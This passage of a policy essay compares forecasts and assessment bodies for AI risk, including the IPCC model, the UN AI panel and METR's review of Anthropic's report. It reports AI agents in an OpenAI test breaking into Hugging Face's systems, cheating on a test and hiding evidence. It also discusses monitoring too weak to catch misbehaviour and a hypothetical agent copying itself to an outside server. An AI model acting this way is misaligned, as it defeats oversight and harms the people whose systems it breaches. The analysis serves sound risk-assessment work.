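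Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that does not rest on beliefs reasonable people can reject. If it stopped companies from publishing their AI models, for example, telling the people harmed that some forecasters put the risk at 3% would be a poor justification. This argument is a good reason to demand evidence as well as a number, but it depends on a value judgment about who should bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want restrictions, so they discuss why forecasters might exaggerate the risk but set aside why forecasters might underestimate it. Someone who thought an uncontrolled AI much worse than a needless restriction could place the burden on developers instead.

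An official who rejects the probability estimates must still decide whether to act. Under the precaution rule, refusing to act has the same effect as believing that the risk is below the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that would do some good across a range of possible risks, even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible where such policies exist, and resembles Stoto's advice to stop arguing when every reasonable estimate leads to the same choice. It does not help an official decide on a costly precaution that is worthwhile if the risk is 3% but wasteful if it is 0.01%.

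### What forecasts can still contribute

Critics sometimes overstate what defenders of forecasting claim. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that teams of forecasters may agree because they share a mistake. They expect the most useful forecasts to cover the next one to five years, when people can check them and adjust policy. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, so the two sides disagree mainly about the long-range figures.

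Even an unreliable long-range forecast can help to locate a disagreement. When both groups in the tournament gave numbers under the same assumption, their answers showed that the worried group's expectation of faster AI progress explained only part of the gap. The figures were useful for comparing people's reasoning, which requires much less accuracy than setting policy.

Policymakers need to know what a forecast assumes about government action. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk from AI is 5% without regulation and 1% with it. One is 90% sure that governments will regulate and gives an overall risk of 1.4%. The other thinks regulation has only a 10% chance and gives 4.6%. They disagree only about whether governments will regulate, but an official who compared the totals would think they disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The official might also cite the 1.4% as a reason not to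 regulate, although it is low only because the forecaster expected regulation.

Karger and colleagues would avoid this by asking forecasters to estimate the risk if a policy took effect immediately and if it did not. Both forecasters would then report that regulation reduces the risk by four points, which is the figure needed to apply the precaution rule. The Delphi study's two scenarios came closer to this approach, but "practical safety measures" is too broad to show which measure accounted for the difference.

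### Reporting ignorance separately

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) attributes some of the disagreement to asking for a single probability. Its example is a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, called Belief. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides have the same proportion of stars as the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

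For AI, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability from the evidence alone, as C ÷ (C + N). He applies this to the opening forecasts in the adversarial collaboration, with invented figures:

| | Will happen | Will not happen | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
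|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

Both forecasters find the evidence for catastrophe equally weak, although one's probability is 250 times the other's. They disagree about how much evidence there is against it. Nobody knows whether the actual participants thought this way, because the organisers did not ask. Lohn therefore suggests that officials also ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that one will not.

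These questions would be easy to add, and the answers could show which side's reasons to examine. The answers would be no easier to verify than probabilities, as Lohn admits, and they can be harder to combine. In one of his examples, two experts have degrees of certainty in catastrophe of 15% and 20%. If they are ignorant about everything else, their combined Belief is 32%. If they are certain that the rest of the probability belongs to "no catastrophe", their combined Belief is about 4% by one standard rule and 3% by another.

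An official would also need a new decision rule. Suppose a precaution is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. For both experts in the table, the Belief in catastrophe is far below 1% and the Plausibility is far above it. An official who acted only on positive evidence would reject the precaution, while one who wanted catastrophe ruled out before forgoing the precaution would adopt it. The two officials could agree on every figure in the table and still choose differently because they disagree about which mistake would be worse.

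## International assessment panels for climate and AI

Since 1988, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has given governments a shared account of the science as a starting point for climate negotiations. Governments worried about AI have had to choose among separate forecasts with different definitions and very different answers. Since 2023, they have backed two efforts to produce a shared account for AI.

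### How the IPCC works

IPCC authors assess published research and do no new research for their reports. Governments and scientific organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors for their expertise and to balance regions, disciplines and institutions. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023).

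*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reaches agreement. Its authors divide into three working groups, on the physical climate, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit it. They meet repeatedly to argue over the evidence instead of voting, and when they cannot agree, they can describe the rival interpretations. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts in several rounds.

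The best-known part of each report is a short Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates review it line by line and propose changes, which the scientists can veto if the science does not support them. Governments are not supposed to reopen approved findings later in the UN's climate negotiations. Stoto's board would have placed no such expectation on the parties to a dispute.

Governments can use the veto to keep true statements out of the summary as well as false ones. In 2014 they could not agree on charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, so the summary on limiting climate change omitted them. The data were accurate, but some governments feared that the grouping would affect who had to cut emissions.

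IPCC reports must be policy-relevant without being policy-prescriptive. The panel can tell governments how fast emissions would have to fall to keep warming below 2°C and what damage this would avoid, but not whether to pursue that goal. Governments also help decide what each report covers, which matters for the same reason as in the Minnesota power-line dispute.

### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors use two scales to express uncertainty. One ties words to probabilities. These are its main terms:

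| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale, for confidence, runs from very low to very high. It reflects how much good evidence there is for a finding, how consistent that evidence is, and how far experts agree. Suppose one coin has come up heads in half of 10,000 tosses, and a second coin is badly bent and has never been tossed. An assessor who doesn't know which side the bend favours might give both coins a 50% chance of heads, with very high confidence for the first and very low confidence for the second.

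Fixed definitions of probability terms prevent the confusion over "likely" that Morgan found on an EPA committee. But the terms are too coarse for some decisions about rare harms. Ana's estimate of 5% and Ben's of 0.5% both count as "very unlikely", although their shared threshold of 2% lies between the two estimates. The AI experts' and superforecasters' median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament also both count as "very unlikely".

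Readers also don't always adopt the definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The answers tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when the volunteers could look up the definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words brought the answers closer to what the IPCC meant. A later study in 24 countries found much the same.

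Such misreadings can look like differences in values. Suppose Cara takes a precaution only if the risk is above 10%, and she reads "very unlikely" as 20%. She will want the precaution, although the panel meant a risk below 10%. A neighbour who has the same values but knows the panel's definition will oppose it, and may conclude that Cara is more cautious.

### The 2007 sea-level range

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending partly on emissions. The range covered the expansion of seawater as it warms and the melting of ice. It left out any future rapid changes in the flow of ice from the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets into the sea, because scientists did not understand that process well enough to model it.

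The summary disclosed the omission and explained that the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if the flow of ice increased in step with temperature. Larger values were also possible, but too little was known to give an upper limit.

But the range itself looked complete. An engineer who designed a sea wall for the top of the range would have planned for 59 centimetres. Including the extra ice flow would have raised that to as much as 79. The IPCC's 2001 report had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres, but it covered a slightly different period and treated uncertainty differently. A reader who compared only the two ranges might have concluded that the worst case had become less bad.

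Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised the IPCC's emphasis on consensus the same year. Bommasani, who cites them, explains that authors can agree most easily on expected outcomes backed by numerical estimates, so seeking consensus can lead them to play down the extremes. In the IPCC's defence, any figure for ice flow would have been close to a guess. It would still have been better to mention the missing process alongside the range, because people are more likely to repeat a range than the caveat that follows it.

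For very high emissions, the IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely sea level rise of up to about one metre by 2100, and added, with low confidence, that a rise of nearly two metres could not be ruled out. An engineer could build a sea wall for a one-metre rise and leave room to raise it later.

Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A panel that published only what all its members accepted would therefore say the least about these risks, even though some members worry about them most.

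### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, leads it. 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. A second edition followed in February 2026.

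The AI panel's report, like the IPCC's, summarises existing evidence and does not recommend policies. Governments do not approve its text line by line. The authors can also use work that has not been peer reviewed, which they judge by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limits. This makes the report faster to produce, but it leaves more to the authors' judgment, and a different team could reasonably have chosen different sources.

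The 2025 edition described three groups of experts who disagree about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer restrain an AI system. Some consider it "implausible", some "likely to occur", and some a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because it would be so severe (quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*).

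Reporting each group's view separately is fairer than a compromise that nobody believes. The contributors included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust such forecasts. But the passage does not give the number of experts in each group or the probability meant by "modest", so an official applying the precaution rule could not tell whether the third group's estimate was above or below the threshold.

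The three groups could also have had different events in mind. One expert might count any AI system escaping its developer's control for a day as a loss of control, while another counts only a permanent loss of human control over the world. Asking each contributor for the probability of the same defined event, or for an explicit refusal to give one, would have shown how much they still disagreed when judging the same thing.

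### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries had applied. The Secretary-General proposed the final list, which included no more than two members of any nationality. Members serve for three years, according to the United Nations Information Center. They elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

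The panel's rules on independence differ from the IPCC's. The United Nations' *FAQ* explains that members serve in a personal capacity, disclose financial and other interests, and do not need UN approval for their findings. Governments therefore cannot remove a sentence they dislike, but they also do not commit themselves to the findings the way they do when they approve an IPCC summary.

The United States has particular reason not to feel bound by the panel's findings. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The panel has American members, but its findings are less useful as a shared factual basis if the country where most AI development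 takes place does not accept them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. The panel calls the text a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell from this who disagreed with what. In the executive summary, the panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it gives no probability, and readers could take "may" to mean 0.01% or 50%.

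The panel is more precise about what nobody knows. It could not draw confident conclusions about how AI will affect employment, for example, or about how much AI increases the danger of an engineered pandemic. It also explains that forecasts of economic growth from AI diverge because economists make different assumptions about how quickly businesses will adopt AI and how many new kinds of work it will create. Knowing this is more useful to officials than knowing only that economists disagree, because it shows them which data to collect.

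Governments restricted the panel to non-military matters when they created it, so its report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological risks. An official who added up only the risks the report covers would underestimate the total, even if every assessment in it were right.

The panel can also publish short briefs between its annual reports. Its first brief, in September 2026, covered an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. While OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out multistep tasks on their own, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period examined.

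The panel treated the incident as an example of misalignment, in which a capable system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users intend. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* explains that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and hide the evidence. The case is good evidence that such behaviour can occur outside an artificial experiment, but one case cannot show how often it will happen or how likely it is to lead to a catastrophe.

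The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. At least five of the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, also contributed to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two bodies would be weaker evidence than agreement between two entirely separate groups.

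### Could an IPCC for AI work?

In 2023, Ho and colleagues, who included Bengio and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI. They doubted that it could build a scientific consensus, because there was relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI, whereas climate science was an established discipline that could resist political pressure. They argued that including more countries would make a commission more legitimate but could make agreement harder. They thought smaller advisory panels with less political authority might respond faster.

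*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2026 workshop of 22 experts. Participants liked the way the IPCC compares results from many independent models, but they thought its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates. AI companies and the governments that support them would have similar reasons to play down risks.

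The workshop's participants expected to need several models of AI risk, partly because different decisions require different kinds of estimate. Suppose the expected yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks is $1 billion in one model and $20 billion in another, but in both models better software security would prevent more of the damage than staff training would. A government with a fixed budget can rely on that ranking, but one deciding whether to spend $5 billion on security still has to find out which model is more accurate.

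Models can also differ because they include different events. A model of three kinds of attack will usually give a lower total than a model of ten, even if the teams agree about those three. Jackson and colleagues warn that most models cover only part of the possible harm and may be better read as lower bounds. An assessment body could prevent some false disagreements by making every team list the attacks it counted. Stoto similarly wanted the gas terminal experts to agree on the situation first.

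Bommasani would have consensus built at NeurIPS, an annual machine learning conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best summary of the evidence, but thinks summarising existing agreement is different from helping experts reach it. He wrote before the UN panel took shape.

He suggests starting with three pilots: a year-round working group, a track for research papers on contested policy questions, and debates with surveys of attendees before and after. The surveys are the most promising for comparing assessments, since everyone would answer the same question. They would also show whether hearing both sides changes people's minds, which nobody measured in the science court trials.

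One of his sample topics is which AI models a law should cover. A US executive order under President Biden used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations during training. A consensus on the right threshold would have to combine a factual judgment about how well a threshold picks out dangerous models with a value judgment about how many harmless models a law should burden in order to catch one dangerous one.

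Some researchers would object that NeurIPS should stick to science, or that its members disagree too much. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people with opposing views can agree on how to reduce an uncertainty. A more serious problem is that AI companies provide much of the conference's funding. He believes conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, but rules designed for reviewing individual papers may not be enough when a whole industry has a stake in the answer.

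### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The international panels rely mostly on published research, while the testing organisation METR has examined confidential evidence from AI companies. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report. One part covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists two other parts, on automated AI research and on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

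METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

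Hammond's idea of false agreement applies here, although the differences are about facts. Suppose a company and a reviewer each estimate the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, the chance that it would try if it could, and the chance that safeguards would then fail. These figures are invented:

| | Able | Would try | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk from a model that is certainly able |
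|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 20% | 1% | 10% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer | 1% | 5% | 40% | 0.02% | 2% |

The company and the reviewer agree exactly about today's model, but once a more capable model arrives, the reviewer's risk estimate is 20 times the company's. If both would pause development at any risk above 1%, only the reviewer would then want to pause. A government that had seen only the matching "low" ratings would not have expected this dispute and might mistake it for a difference in how much each side cares about safety.

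### What redactions do to comparability

METR had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version was therefore judging the same question from different evidence.

Suppose an outside expert reads the public report and gives a 20% chance that the monitoring is too weak to catch serious misbehaviour. METR would give the same estimate from the public evidence, but it has also seen withheld examples that are four times as likely if the monitoring is weak as if it is strong. This raises the odds of weak monitoring from 1:4 to 1:1, so METR's estimate is 50%. The two would agree if they had the same evidence, but an observer cannot tell this from their estimates, and the outside expert cannot check whether "four times as likely"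 is reasonable.

Companies can have good reasons to withhold evidence, for example if it would help someone evade their safeguards. A reviewer could give one rating based on the public evidence and another based on all the evidence. The difference between the ratings would show how much the withheld evidence mattered without revealing what it was.

METR has tried a simpler remedy. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also had the unredacted text and assessed the redactions. Readers still have to trust METR, but it tells them whether important evidence is missing.

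Jackson and colleagues propose several levels of disclosure. The public would see the general findings, while trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios and figures. If two such bodies with no ties to the company saw the same confidential file, their ratings would be comparable.

### Independence, access, speed and common questions

None of these bodies does well on all four counts:

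| | Who controls the text | Evidence | Speed | Common questions and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Authors, with governments approving the summary | Mainly published research | A major report every five to eight years | Fixed terms for likelihood and confidence |
| International AI Safety Report | Expert authors | Public sources, including some without peer review | About once a year | Common topics, with risks described mostly in words |
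| UN panel on AI | Its 40 members | Mainly existing research | Once a year, with briefs in between | Common topics, with risks described mostly in words |
| METR | METR, with limits on what it can publish | Public and confidential company evidence | About two months for the October review | One exercise covering four companies |

Speed matters more in assessing AI than in assessing the climate, because an AI assessment that took as long as the IPCC's would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, that length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports and at least 380-fold in five years.

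Access to evidence is the harder problem. Climate scientists can build on public measurements from weather stations and satellites, but AI companies own much of the evidence about their newest models. The UN panel has no enforcement powers, so a company can decline to show it anything. METR sees more but depends on the companies' cooperation, and a company that disliked one review could share less for the next.

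More independence from governments can also weaken a panel's political legitimacy. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy, and lose authority if they don't. Losing some detail through IPCC-style approval may be acceptable if the process stops governments from disputing the basic facts later. The process would be poorly suited to an urgent brief on a break-in, because weeks of negotiation could make the findings out of date.

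The lack of common questions would be the easiest gap to close. The UN panel could define a few events, such as an AI system causing a stated amount of damage by 2030, and ask its members for probabilities with and without a named safeguard. Publishing every answer, with each member's reasons and confidence, would show disagreements that an average would hide. Members who considered the probabilities meaningless could say so.

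Governments could also ask companies how they would respond to a crisis, regardless of how likely they think it is. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which an independent panel writes a set of crisis scenarios, and AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for responding to each. The plans would follow a standard format so that others could compare them.

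Suppose a scenario states that an AI agent has copied itself to an outside server and that investigators put the chance of serious harm within a week at 5%. One company would shut down the model for all its customers, and another would keep it running while it investigated. The companies cannot be disagreeing about the 5%, because the scenario specifies it. They may still disagree about whether a shutdown would reduce the harm, and the registry would also need their answers to that question before anyone could attribute the difference to values.
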